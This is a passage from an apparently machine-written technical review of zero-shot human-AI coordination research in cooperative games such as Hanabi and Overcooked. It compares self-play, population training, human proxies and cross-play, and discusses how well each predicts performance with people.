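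|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, small randomness bonus | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play, large randomness bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 (2021) | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 (newer version) | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| Programs written by a language model | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Self-play guided by written conventions | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

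The large randomness bonus gave the best cross-play score in the table but the worst score with the human proxies. Its agents had all learned to play the same way, but that way differed from how people play. The newer version of off-belief learning also beat the older one in cross-play but did worse with the proxies. High cross-play is still a useful minimum requirement, since a method whose own runs can't work together is unlikely to work reliably with anyone else.

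The language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, wrote programs to play the game and tested them only in self-play. Programs from separate runs coordinated with each other less well than the best trained agents did, but they lost almost no performance when paired with the human proxies. This may be because the model had learned from human writing and so shared some background with people. Chirra and colleagues found that the models could recall most of the H-group conventions for Hanabi without being shown them.

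For the last row, they gave another model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a written description of the conventions and had it write programs that followed them. They then trained new agents by self-play, penalizing them for departing from a program's choices. These agents averaged 21.97 when paired with the convention bot, more than the 21.05 the bot averages with a copy of itself.

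## How do self-play and population-trained agents perform with human partners?

Self-play agents usually score lower with people than with copies of themselves. In the cooking game Overcooked, an agent trained with a crude model of a human did better with people than self-play agents did, although the difference was smaller than simulations had suggested. In Hanabi, one learned agent scored about as well with people as a hand-written program, but the people strongly preferred the program. Most researchers test their agents only with other programs, and those tests can be a poor guide to how the agents perform with people.

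### The kitchen and the simulated human

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked in which two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The cooks have 400 steps to serve as many soups as possible.

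| Layout | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily bump into each other. |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs. |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to get past each other in a ring-shaped corridor. |
| Forced Coordination | The cooks can't collide, but neither can serve a soup alone. |
| Counter Circuit | It is quicker to pass onions over a counter than to carry them around it, but this isn't obvious. |

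Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of people online to play the game. After discarding incomplete and very poor games, they had 12 to 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 steps long. They randomly split these games in half and used behaviour cloning to train a model on each half. One model served as a training partner for agents, and the other as the human proxy in tests.

The clones were crude and sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other, so a fixed rule made them act at random after three steps in the same place. On the first three layouts, most clones paired with themselves scored about as well as an average human, but they did much worse on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

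The experiment compared six agents:

- an agent trained by self-play;
- an agent from the population of three described in the first section, which used population-based training;
- a joint planner, which worked out a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took one step and then planned again;
- the training clone itself;
- a human-aware agent, which learned by reinforcement learning with the training clone as its partner;
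- a human-aware planner, which used the training clone to predict its partner's moves.

On most layouts, the human-aware agent began training in self-play and gradually switched to training with the clone. Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often never learned to play well, because they could rely on the clone to earn the points.

### Results with the proxy

The self-play and population-trained agents did very well when paired with themselves, but struggled to match even the training clone when paired with the human proxy. The human-aware agent did better with the proxy than all three.

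Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with the proxy, to see how well any agent could do with it. Together they scored less than a pair of self-play agents, because the proxy made mistakes that no partner could fully make up for. But the new agent scored far more with the proxy than the self-play agent did, so the self-play agent's poor result came partly from the proxy's mistakes and partly from responding badly to the proxy.

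The planners ran on only two layouts because they needed so much computation. The joint planner outscored the self-play agents when each played with itself, but its score fell sharply with the proxy, largely because its plans relied on efficient movement and the proxy moved much more slowly. A planner that knew the proxy's exact policy avoided this problem. One that used the training clone to predict the proxy did much worse, because both players chose their moves deterministically and often got stuck in loops. A planner can therefore perform much worse if it treats a slightly wrong model of the human as exact.

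### The trial with 60 people

Each of 60 people then played all five layouts with one of three agents. The type of agent significantly affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, *p* < .01). The human-aware agent beat both the self-play agent (*p* = .01) and the population-trained agent (*p* < .01). On some layouts, people playing with it outscored pairs of people.

The human-aware agent performed best on three layouts and about as well as the better of the two other agents on the remaining two. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it did less well on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit because the clone was a very poor model of people there. The agent had a different problem in Asymmetric Advantages, where it had learned to leave most of the work to its partner when it started from one of the two positions.

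The human-aware agent's lead over the self-play agent also depends on which games are counted. Many participants seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking, for example by getting in its way. Carroll and colleagues removed these games and some broken ones, 41 in all, before computing their results. With all the data included, the human-aware agent still beat the population-trained agent, but its lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (*p* = .06).

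The differences between agents were smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learned the agents' habits during a game and worked around them, which the proxy could not do. Such adaptation would help the self-play agent most, since its habits were the most awkward.

### Collisions, waiting and bad predictions

In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually allowed for movement in only one direction during any given part of the task. People went both ways, so they often collided with the agent, which kept pushing forward until they gave way. The human-aware agent was more flexible. It took the shortest path when fetching soup, even if a person was in the way, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

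In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot, so it would wait for a soup from that pot while the human filled the bottom one. In Cramped Room, it always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when a person was standing in the corner it needed to pass through. People soon learned to keep out of its way. These informal observations show how a habit that is harmless when the agent plays with a copy of itself can waste a human partner's time.

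Carroll and colleagues also measured how well each policy predicted the moves that people made in these games. The clones did reasonably well, but the self-play and population-trained policies did badly. The published figures understate the difference because the scoring treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 to avoid numerical errors. This mostly helped the self-play and population-trained policies, which most often gave a person's actual move a probability near zero.

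### Was it the human data or just the variety?

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for why practising with a clone helped. A clone plays more erratically than a trained agent, so a learner that practises with it meets a wider range of situations. Any erratic partner might have helped as much, whether or not it resembled a person.

Carroll and colleagues doubted that unfamiliar situations explained the trained agents' failure, for two reasons. Population-based training should also make an agent more robust, yet it did no better than self-play. And the joint planner did badly with the human proxy, even though a planner can work out a sensible plan from any position. The first reason is weak, because the population had only three members and the copying made them alike. The planner is better evidence, but it shows only that wrong expectations about a partner can cause failure,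 not that they did so in the trained agents. To separate the two explanations, the experiment needed an agent trained with an equally erratic partner unrelated to human data. Carroll and colleagues accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations, such as arbitrary kitchen layouts, might recover most of the lost performance.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found support for the rival explanation. Ten agents trained by ordinary self-play, and another ten by self-play that started episodes from varied positions. These positions came from games between agents in the group, but each agent still trained only with copies of itself, so the agents could not develop a shared convention. The table gives average scores.

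| Layout | Ordinary self-play, with itself | Ordinary self-play, with other runs | Varied starts, with itself | Varied starts, with other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Unfamiliar positions therefore explain much of the failure between agents. Varied starting positions almost closed the gap in Forced Coordination. The largest remaining gap is in Coordination Ring, perhaps because agents from two runs can still tend to move in opposite directions around the ring. None of these tests involved people, who may create positions that no pair of agents would.

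Training from varied starts helped much less in new kitchens where only one cook could see the recipe, because a cook who knows a position can still misread a partner's signal. In one of these kitchens, agents scored 156 when paired with themselves and −17 when paired with agents from other training runs. Each run had invented different signals for the recipe, so the mixed pairs kept delivering the wrong soup. The human-aware agent's advantage in the 2019 trial may therefore have come partly from experience of a wider range of positions and partly from training with a partner that resembled people, and the trial can't show how much each contributed.

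### Hanabi scores and preferences

Hanabi is a harder test of coordination, because players must interpret each other's hints. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) collects scores from earlier work. An other-play agent averaged 22.5 with partners from other training runs and 15.8 with people. A self-play agent with the extra card-prediction task averaged 21.1 with partners from other runs but only 9.2 with people. Cross-play ranked the two agents in the same order as play with people did, but the gap between them was 1.4 points in cross-play and 6.6 with people. Test conditions varied, and the trial with people used only two shuffles of the deck, so these numbers are rough.

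Siu and colleagues then ran their own trial, in which 29 people played three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The participants did not know which agent was which. The scores did not differ significantly (*p* = .709), but the trial was too small to establish that the two agents were equally good.

Participants favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about which agent was the better partner, which covered trust, mutual understanding, reliability and skill. Three participants scored 24 out of 25 in at least one game with the other-play agent. Over three games with each agent, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with the other-play agent and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, but all three still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed.

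Experienced players rated the other-play agent much lower than novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. One participant complained after the agent ignored several hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some people found that playing with the agent took little mental effort, but often only because they had given up on working with it.

A larger trial by the same group found more favourable results for learned agents. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people each play four games with one agent and four with another, drawn from a pool of eight. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings, so people don't dislike all learned partners. The other-play agent again received low ratings, even though it had the best average score of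 the eight when paired with a wide range of other programs.

The table shows how well different scores predicted the teamwork ratings, leaving out an agent that played at random. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Score | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| With people | 0.20 |
| With itself | 0.17 |
| With other runs of the same method (learned agents only) | 0.23 |
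| With a range of other programs | 0.05 (not significant) |

Even the score people achieved with an agent explains only about 4% of the variation in their ratings. Some of the rest must reflect differences between people, since two players can rate the same agent differently. Visible blunders also seem to matter. Participants could press a button whenever a move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to determine that the card was unplayable.

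Researchers have begun to develop standard questionnaires for such judgements. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents two, based on studies with 409 people. In one study, 94 people played Hanabi with another person and with two artificial agents.

People can also be poor partners for strangers. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes a Hanabi trial in which human experts and two agents built with human data each played with a variety of unfamiliar people. Both agents outscored the experts overall, even though the experts had all played for more than 500 hours. The experts did clearly better when their partners were also experts, although each group played only a few games. How well an agent compares with a human partner therefore depends partly on who the other player is.

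### What human proxies miss

For their 2025 Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues built Hanabi proxies that are far better than the Overcooked clones. The proxies also began as clones, which, when paired with themselves, scored zero in 11% or 18% of games, depending on the version. Further self-play cut that share to 0.1% or less.

The extra training made the proxies slightly less accurate as models of people. They chose the same move as the human in 63% of unseen situations, 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the clones did. They still gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information about the cards they played.

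The challenge scores agents on how well they play with the proxies and how well they predict human moves. In the last column below, lower is better, and assigning equal probability to each of the game's 20 possible moves would score about 3.0.

| Two-player agent | Average score with proxies | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with a clone as partner | 19.41 | 10.82 |
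| Partner population (fictitious co-play) | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Clone of 1,858 released games | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The clone predicted people best but was the worst partner. The agent that trained with a clone was a good partner but predicted human moves much worse than guessing would. Self-play did badly at both prediction and partnering. Self-play and the partner population were each trained only once, so the exact scores may not be typical.

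The proxies imitate only players who use the H-group conventions. Their moves depend on what has happened so far in the current game, so they can respond to an odd hint, but unlike people, they don't learn from one game to the next. In the 2021 trial, participants scored significantly higher in their second set of three games than in their first. Dizdarević and colleagues checked the proxies against recorded games and left direct play with people to future work.

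A proxy can also favour agents that trained on similar data. In the Overcooked study, the proxy and the training clone were built by the same method, each from half of the same set of games. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the clone was probably closer to the proxy than to a real person. The test therefore probably exaggerated the benefit of training with the clone, while the proxy's inability to adapt exaggerated the disadvantage of self-play.

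### What cross-play misses

Cross-play is good at exposing incompatible conventions. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a game in which four agents must reach four different destinations. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the destinations, and each self-play run settles on its own assignment. The self-play agents scored an average of 990 with agents from their own run and 77 with agents from other runs.

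But a high cross-play score may only mean that agents from all the runs share a habit. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents trained by Gessler and colleagues scored almost as well with agents from other runs as with themselves. When the same researchers played that layout with agents released after the 2019 study, however, they could disrupt the agents' play by leaving plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners, or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down. If no trained agent leaves plates on counters, cross-play won't reveal this weakness. The Hanabi agents trained with a large randomness bonus likewise did very well with agents from other runs but badly with human proxies.

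Training runs might share habits only because they share code. Wolski and colleagues found no sign of this when they varied the code for other-play, but their test could not detect habits that the method itself produces. They also warn against using too few runs, because a few weak ones could make a whole version of the code look incompatible. In one version, three of the eight runs were noticeably weaker than the rest.

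Cross-play rankings can also depend on the choice of artificial partners. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) split the controls of a simulated spacecraft so that one player fires the main engine and the other fires the side thrusters. They trained agents to run the main engine with four kinds of partner, one of which had delayed reactions and limited perception, as people do. They then tested each agent with partners it had not trained with.

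| Training partners | Score with new partners of the same kind | Score with the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Partner population (fictitious co-play) | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| A partner that learned alongside the agent | 242.7 | 222.7 |
| Partners with human-like limits | 203.4 | 266.6 |

The agent trained with human-like limits is last in one column and first in the other, mainly because its own kind of partner was the hardest for every agent to work with. When Simmons and colleagues compared it with each of the two population methods, using identical partners that neither agent had trained with, it scored about the same. The usual cross-play score, which pairs an agent only with partners of its own kind, would have ranked it far behind both methods.

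Ordinary artificial partners also play unlike people. In a pilot with 20 people, programs without the human-like limits pressed the side thrusters 6.12 times a second, while the people pressed them 0.94 times. With the limits, the programs' rate fell to 1.62.

Results from cross-play and proxies sometimes match results with people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested six methods with 73 people on two Overcooked layouts. The method that did best in cross-play and with a cloned proxy also scored highest with people, who rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. All three tests can evidently identify a clear winner, but this is weaker evidence that they would correctly rank methods with closer scores.

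Simmons and colleagues say that researchers have rarely tested directly whether cross-play rankings hold with human partners. They plan to have 100 people each play with all four types of agent, then compare the resulting ranking with the cross-play ranking.

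## Can a population of varied artificial partners take the place of people?

In the cooking game Overcooked, an agent trained without human data, using a varied population of artificial partners, played better with people than an agent trained with a model that imitated human play. The usual theoretical argument for the method is too weak to explain this success, because no artificial partner plays enough like a person. Variety seems to help less when players have to interpret each other's signals or commit before seeing what their partner does.

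### The coverage argument

An agent that works well with every member of a population should also work well with a person who plays much like one of them. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* uses this idea to give a lower bound on the agent's score with people, and a basic version of the bound is easy to derive.

Let A be the trained agent, H the person, and P the population member who plays most like H. Let ε be the largest distance, over all situations, between P's and H's action probabilities, where distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If P goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, while H goes left 60% and right 40%, the distance in that situation is 0.1.

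Now imagine A playing one game with P and another with H, with the same random draws behind both. We can arrange the draws so that P and H choose the same action with probability at least 1 − ε whenever they are in the same situation. Over *T* steps, they make the same choices throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)*ᵀ*, and then the two scores are equal. Otherwise the scores differ by at most *G*, the highest possible score, if the lowest is zero. Therefore:

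A's average score with H ≥ A's average score with P − *G*(1 − (1 − ε)*ᵀ*)

The table gives the possible loss as a share of *G*.

| Distance ε | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked games last 400 steps, so a partner who differs from the person on one move in a hundred leaves almost no guarantee. A more careful count, which assumes that no single step can be worth more than 1/400 of *G*, gives less weight to late differences but lowers the bound only from 98% to 76%.

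Real distances are far larger than 0.01. Even the Hanabi proxies from the previous section, which learned from human games, matched the person's move only 63% of the time. If each match were independent, the chance of matching ten moves in a row would be about 1%.

The argument also requires A to do well with P in particular, but training usually maximises the average score over the whole population. An agent that averages 90% of the highest score over 32 partners could still score zero with three of them. The entropy method therefore picks difficult partners more often during training, which raises the lowest scores as well as the average.

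The bound is so loose because it is calculated as if any difference in behaviour could ruin the game. Most differences are harmless. For example, a cook who takes another route to the pot still delivers the onion. A population that includes the differences that affect the result can therefore prepare an agent to play with people, even if none of its members plays like a person, but only experiments can show whether a population includes them.

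### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues named their method fictitious co-play after fictitious play, because both use past versions of the other players. The partner population, described in the first section, consists of 32 self-play agents, each saved untrained, half-trained and fully trained. The 96 partners take no more training than 32 would, because every self-play run passes through the earlier stages anyway. In each episode, the new agent plays with one partner drawn at random. Its network has a memory, so the agent can adjust to what its partner has done so far in the game.

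Removing the early saves, which left only finished agents in the population, cut the full method's average with a human proxy from 10.6 soups a game to 4.7. Four self-play runs were enough for 8.4 soups if the early saves were included, so the range of skill apparently mattered more than the number of conventions. Performance levelled off at about 32 runs, and 128 runs averaged 10.8.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games. Partners changed from game to game, and after every second game the participants said which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams of a person and the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the alternatives.

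| Alternative partner | Difference in soups delivered | Preference for fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | t(1707) = 12.3, *p* < .001 | *p* < .001 |
| Agent from 32 that learned together | t(1707) = 8.2, *p* < .001 | *p* = .011 |
| Agent trained with a human clone | t(1707) = 7.8, *p* < .001 | *p* = .047 |
| Fictitious co-play without early saves | t(797) = 14.4, *p* < .001 | *p* = .003 |

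Recordings of the games suggest why including partners saved early in training helped. People spent little time moving. A self-play agent rarely encounters this in training, but the fictitious co-play agent had seen it in its less skilled partners. In kitchens with two pots, the fictitious co-play agent also used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

The trial doesn't show that human data is useless, because the clone learned from half of a set of only 25 games and was the sole training partner for its agent. Strouse and colleagues also warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population, and that their method may produce poor partners if people approach a task in a way that its reward doesn't reflect.

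### What other kinds of variety are for

Agents trained from different random starting points may still behave alike, so researchers have looked for ways to create variety on purpose, each addressing a particular failure.

| Source of variety | Failure it was meant to fix | Tested with human partners? |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts and early saves | A self-play agent knows one convention and one level of skill | Yes, 114 people |
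| Entropy bonus | Separate runs may learn similar habits | Yes |
| Hidden rewards | All the partners want the highest score, but people may want something else | Yes, 60 people |
| Low cross-play with mixed-play | Partners may move differently but follow the same strategy | Yes, 25 people |
| Generative partner model | A fixed set of partners leaves gaps | Yes |
| Partners written as code | Partners may differ in ways that a person wouldn't consider meaningful | No |
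| Human limits on reaction and perception | Artificial partners react faster and see more precisely than people | Not yet |

The entropy bonus rewards members of the population for doing what the others don't. Let *p̄*(*a*) be the probability that a randomly chosen member takes action *a* in the current situation. A member that takes this action receives an extra reward of −α log *p̄*(*a*), where α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose there are two members and two routes. If both always go left, *p̄*(left) is 1 and the bonus is zero. If one switches to the right, each route has a probability of 1/2, and both earn a bonus of 0.69α.

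This makes the actions more varied, but all the members are still trying to earn the game's reward. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, give an example from a kitchen game that accepts both onion soup and tomato soup. Onion soup is quicker to make, so every partner in a fictitious co-play population learned to make only onion soup. When a partner started a tomato soup, the agent trained with that population added onions to it, which made the soup worthless.

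Their solution is to give one of the two players in each self-play run a hidden reward, while the other still pursues the real score. The hidden reward is a weighted sum of events, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, with weights drawn at random. Yu and colleagues keep the partners whose behaviour differs most, add an equal number from the entropy method, for 36 in all, and train the final agent with this population.

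They also prove that for any fixed human policy, some hidden reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a player whose reward is always zero is indifferent between all policies. In practice, the method depends on whether random weights on a short list of events happen to produce people's preferences.

With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the new agent scored 277.9 and the fictitious co-play agent scored 15.6. The results with 60 people were more mixed. In two of the simpler kitchens, all the methods scored about the same. In a kitchen with many different orders, the new agent averaged 382.5, compared with 317 to 324 for the others. People also preferred the new agent when they could play freely and try different behaviour.

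### Partners that are really incompatible

Entropy can reward trivial differences. Two pairs of cooks may divide the work the same way but take different paths, and a member of one pair could replace a member of the other without lowering the score. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) therefore measures difference by cross-play, the score when partners from different conventions play together. It adds conventions to the population one at a time, training each to score well with itself and badly with the earlier convention it is most compatible with.

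However, the training can produce partners that sabotage strangers instead of partners with different strategies. In one example, a cook begins by leaving a plate in an odd place. A copy of that cook picks it up, and the two then work normally. If the plate stays where it is, the cook treats its partner as a stranger and ruins the game. Cross-play scores are then low even if both partners would otherwise follow the same strategy, and an agent that trains with such saboteurs learns little about people.

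Sarkar and colleagues prevent this sabotage with mixed-play. An episode opens with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves, then switches without notice to ordinary self-play, which counts towards the score. A cook that sees an abandoned plate can no longer be sure its partner is a stranger, so sabotage can hurt the cook's own team.

Mixed-play was tested in a small game where two players on a line try to land on the same spot. Without it, a player deliberately stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games, which ended the game with a large penalty. A moderate amount of mixed-play eliminated this behaviour. Too much reduced variety, and the new convention then played exactly like the old one in 24% of games.

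In a trial with 25 people in Coordination Ring, teams with the full method's agent served an average of 3.68 soups. Teams averaged 2.48 with an agent trained without mixed-play, 2.24 with one trained for statistical variety and 2.08 with a self-play agent. Teams with an expert human partner averaged 3.25, significantly fewer than with the full method's agent (*p* = .045), although the sample was small.

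Sarkar and colleagues also checked which of the eight conventions in their population people followed. Of 5,000 situations from the trial, only 2,349 matched any one convention with a probability above 50%. Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed the convention that plain self-play had found, yet the self-play agent did worst. Its main problem was apparently that it couldn't cope when people departed from a familiar convention, rather than that it had learned an alien one. The population helped even though people often didn't closely match any single member of it, which is hard to reconcile with the simple coverage argument.

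### Filling the gaps with a generative model

A population of separate agents can miss styles of play that fall between them. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) fill these gaps with a model that can produce a new partner for every episode. One network takes the record of a game and compresses the player's style into a short list of numbers. Another predicts the player's next move from those numbers and the player's past moves. After training, a randomly drawn list of numbers gives a new partner, whose style may combine or fall between those in the data.

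The records can come from artificial agents, people or both. When few human games are available, Liang and colleagues find where those players lie among the possible styles and draw more training partners from that region. In their trials with people in Overcooked, the generative model did better than the original populations and a plain clone. They found human data highly effective, especially in a new and more complex kitchen, contrary to earlier published results. Fictitious co-play's win over a clone may therefore reflect the limits of that clone more than the limits of human data in general.

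### Newer partners: written code and human limits

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) replaces trained partners with programs. A language model describes different ways to play, such as specialising in carrying onions to the pot, then writes a program for each. A second model checks the program's play against the description. If they don't match, a third model suggests corrections and the first rewrites the program.

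The agents trained with these programs had the highest average score with unfamiliar scripted partners in all four games tested, but in two games, including Overcooked, their lead over the next best method was within the spread between runs. The table shows each agent's worst result with any one partner in Overcooked.

| Training partners | Average score with the worst partner |
|---|---|
| Written programs | 31.2 |
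| Low cross-play with mixed-play | 11.2 |
| Entropy bonus | 2.3 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0 |
| Self-play agents | 0 |

The programs' score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6. The zeros arose because nearly all the partners in the fictitious co-play population fetched onions, so the agent never learned to do it and couldn't help a partner who only handled dishes. But the scripted test partners were specialists, much like those the language model writes. Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that only a trial with people can show whether this kind of variety helps an agent play with them.

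Simmons and colleagues instead vary their partners' physical limits. In their spacecraft game, each partner takes about 140 to 190 milliseconds to respond, then pauses before it can act again. It also does not detect small changes in speed or tilt. In the pilot, 20 people played alone, and Simmons and colleagues compared their play with the partners' on 22 features. Overall, the limited partners were closer to people (a distance of 4.12) than partners without limits were (7.41). Two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average.

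Slower reactions did not make the partners play like people in every way. The unlimited partners were closer than the limited ones to people in how often they left the controls alone, and people varied much more than the limited partners in how long they fired the main engine. Nobody has yet played alongside the agents trained with these partners, so the partners' value as substitutes for human teammates is untested.

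### The cost of preparing for everyone

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2019 Overcooked study, has raised a more basic objection. He argues that the larger the set of partners an agent must be robust to, the less it can coordinate with any of them. For example, two people who have to say the same word, "Heads" or "Tails", can probably manage it, but nobody can do so with an arbitrary partner.

The objection is correct for choices like this. In the lever game, an agent that knows its partner's lever earns 1 point, but an agent that must prepare for partners on all nine levers earns only 1/9 of a point on average. More generally, adding partners to a set can never raise the score that an agent can guarantee with every partner in it.

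The agent loses much less if it can find out which partner it has. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) use a 16-round game in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In each round, a sender sees a number from 1 to 4 and picks a letter from A to D. A receiver sees only the letter and either guesses the number, for +1 if right and −1 if wrong, or passes for 0. Both then learn the answer.

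There are 24 codes that give each number its own letter. A receiver who knows the code scores 16. If all 24 are equally likely, a receiver with no memory can't do better than pass every time and score 0. But one who remembers the answers can pass on the first appearance of each of three letters, deduce the fourth, and guess correctly from then on. This receiver is ready for every code and scores about 13, which is 3 points less than if it had known the code. If the game had only one round, it would score 0.

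But training may not find this adaptive policy. When Ni and colleagues trained a single best response to a growing population of senders, it drifted towards a fixed compromise. So they grouped partners by how well they worked together and trained a specialist agent for each group. During a game, their system predicts the partner's next aims, such as fetching an onion, and switches to the specialist whose group best fits those predictions.

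In Overcooked, this system matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the players could see only part of the kitchen. Larger populations helped both methods in the hardest kitchen, but helped the specialists more. All the test partners were artificial and were trained in much the same way as the practice partners, which probably made them easier to recognise than people would be.

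Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, describe another problem with larger populations, which is that training can raise the agent's average score while leaving it unable to work with some members. Their method repeatedly identifies those members and gives them more weight when training the next agent. In a study with 130 people, participants preferred the resulting agent to the alternatives on a variety of measures.

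The Overcooked results otherwise give little support to the strong form of Shah's objection. When Strouse and colleagues enlarged their population from 4 self-play runs to 128, the score with the human proxy rose and then levelled off, but never fell substantially. In Yu and colleagues' tomato kitchen, people who preferred onions scored 340.3 with the agent that had also been prepared for tomatoes and 343.7 with the fictitious co-play agent. Simmons and colleagues found that training with slow, inconsistent partners did not make agents perform worse with competent ones later.

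But Overcooked is a favourable case for population training. The players can see everything, a game lasts hundreds of steps, and many habits are compatible. Hanabi is closer to Shah's example, because the same hint can mean different things to different partners. In Hanabi tests by Dizdarević and colleagues, the agent trained with a partner population did clearly worse with human proxies than the one trained with a human clone. That result comes from a single training run, so it supports the objection only weakly.

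Training with varied partners can teach an agent to recognise many possible partners, but not which of them are common among people. This matters most when the agent has to act before it has seen much of its partner. Liang and colleagues' approach addresses this directly by drawing more partners from the region of human-like behaviour, but it requires collecting some human games.

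## Does self-play over many environments teach conventions that people share?

Self-play over many environments teaches only some of the conventions that people share. Agents that train by self-play in a huge range of kitchens collide with people less often than agents trained in one kitchen, and people prefer working with them. But where two ways of coordinating are equally good in every kitchen, agents from separate training runs still settle on different ones, and adding more kitchens does not make training favour the one a person would choose.

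The idea goes back to 2019, when Carroll and colleagues, who had trained a separate agent for each of their five kitchens, proposed future work on training a single agent to work in any kitchen. They conjectured that such an agent would meet many more situations and might also need more general ways of coordinating, so that self-play would be "forced to learn the same protocols that humans would use".

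Self-play over many environments could plausibly teach conventions that people share, because habits that suit only one layout fail in others. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent always used the top pot, which doesn't work in a kitchen whose only pot is at the bottom. An agent that has to cook in any kitchen needs a rule more like "take the onion to the nearest pot with room in it", and a person would probably arrive at the same rule. If this worked for conventions in general, nobody would need to collect human games or train a population of partners.

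### What an average over environments can prove

An environment distribution is a range of maps, layouts or tasks that supplies a new one for each training episode. In two-player zero-sum games, a good average over the distribution guarantees good play on most individual maps. Let *e*(*m*) be the agent's exploitability on map *m*, and let ε be the average of *e*(*m*). Exploitability is never negative, so if a fraction *p* of the maps have an exploitability above δ, those maps alone contribute at least *p*δ to the average. Therefore *p*δ ≤ ε, and

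share of maps with *e*(*m*) > δ ≤ ε/δ.

If ε is 0.02, for example, at most 10% of maps can have an exploitability above 0.2.

The guarantees for ordinary zero-sum games also apply to ε, because we can treat the choice of map as a chance event at the start of one large game. If both players see the map, a worst-case opponent can choose a separate reply for each map, so the agent's exploitability in the large game equals ε. A low-regret learner therefore brings its average policy's ε towards zero.

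However, an agent that plays perfectly on 980 maps out of 1,000 and is completely exploitable on the other 20 also has an ε of 0.02. An opponent who can choose the map will choose one of the 20. The bound applies only to maps from the same distribution. It also requires an upper limit on ε, but training an adversary against the agent, as researchers did with KataGo, gives only a lower limit.

Researchers trained agents across many environments in competitive games before they did so in Overcooked. DeepMind's XLand project (2021) used many generated worlds and games, and a 2023 successor was meant to produce agents that adapt to new tasks about as quickly as people do. Samvelyan and colleagues introduced MAESTRO in 2023 for games such as laser tag and car racing. It chooses the map and the opponent together, favouring combinations where the agent falls furthest short of the score it could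 have achieved. This helps to find rare maps where the agent does badly even though its average shortfall is small.

In collaborative games, a high average score in self-play does not guarantee any success with new partners. For example, two agents might meet in each of a thousand corridors that differ in length, width and lighting, scoring 1 if they pass each other and 0 if they collide. An agent that always steps to its own left scores 1 with a copy of itself in every corridor, and so does an agent that always steps to its own right. If these two agents are paired, they score 0 in every corridor, however many corridors there are.

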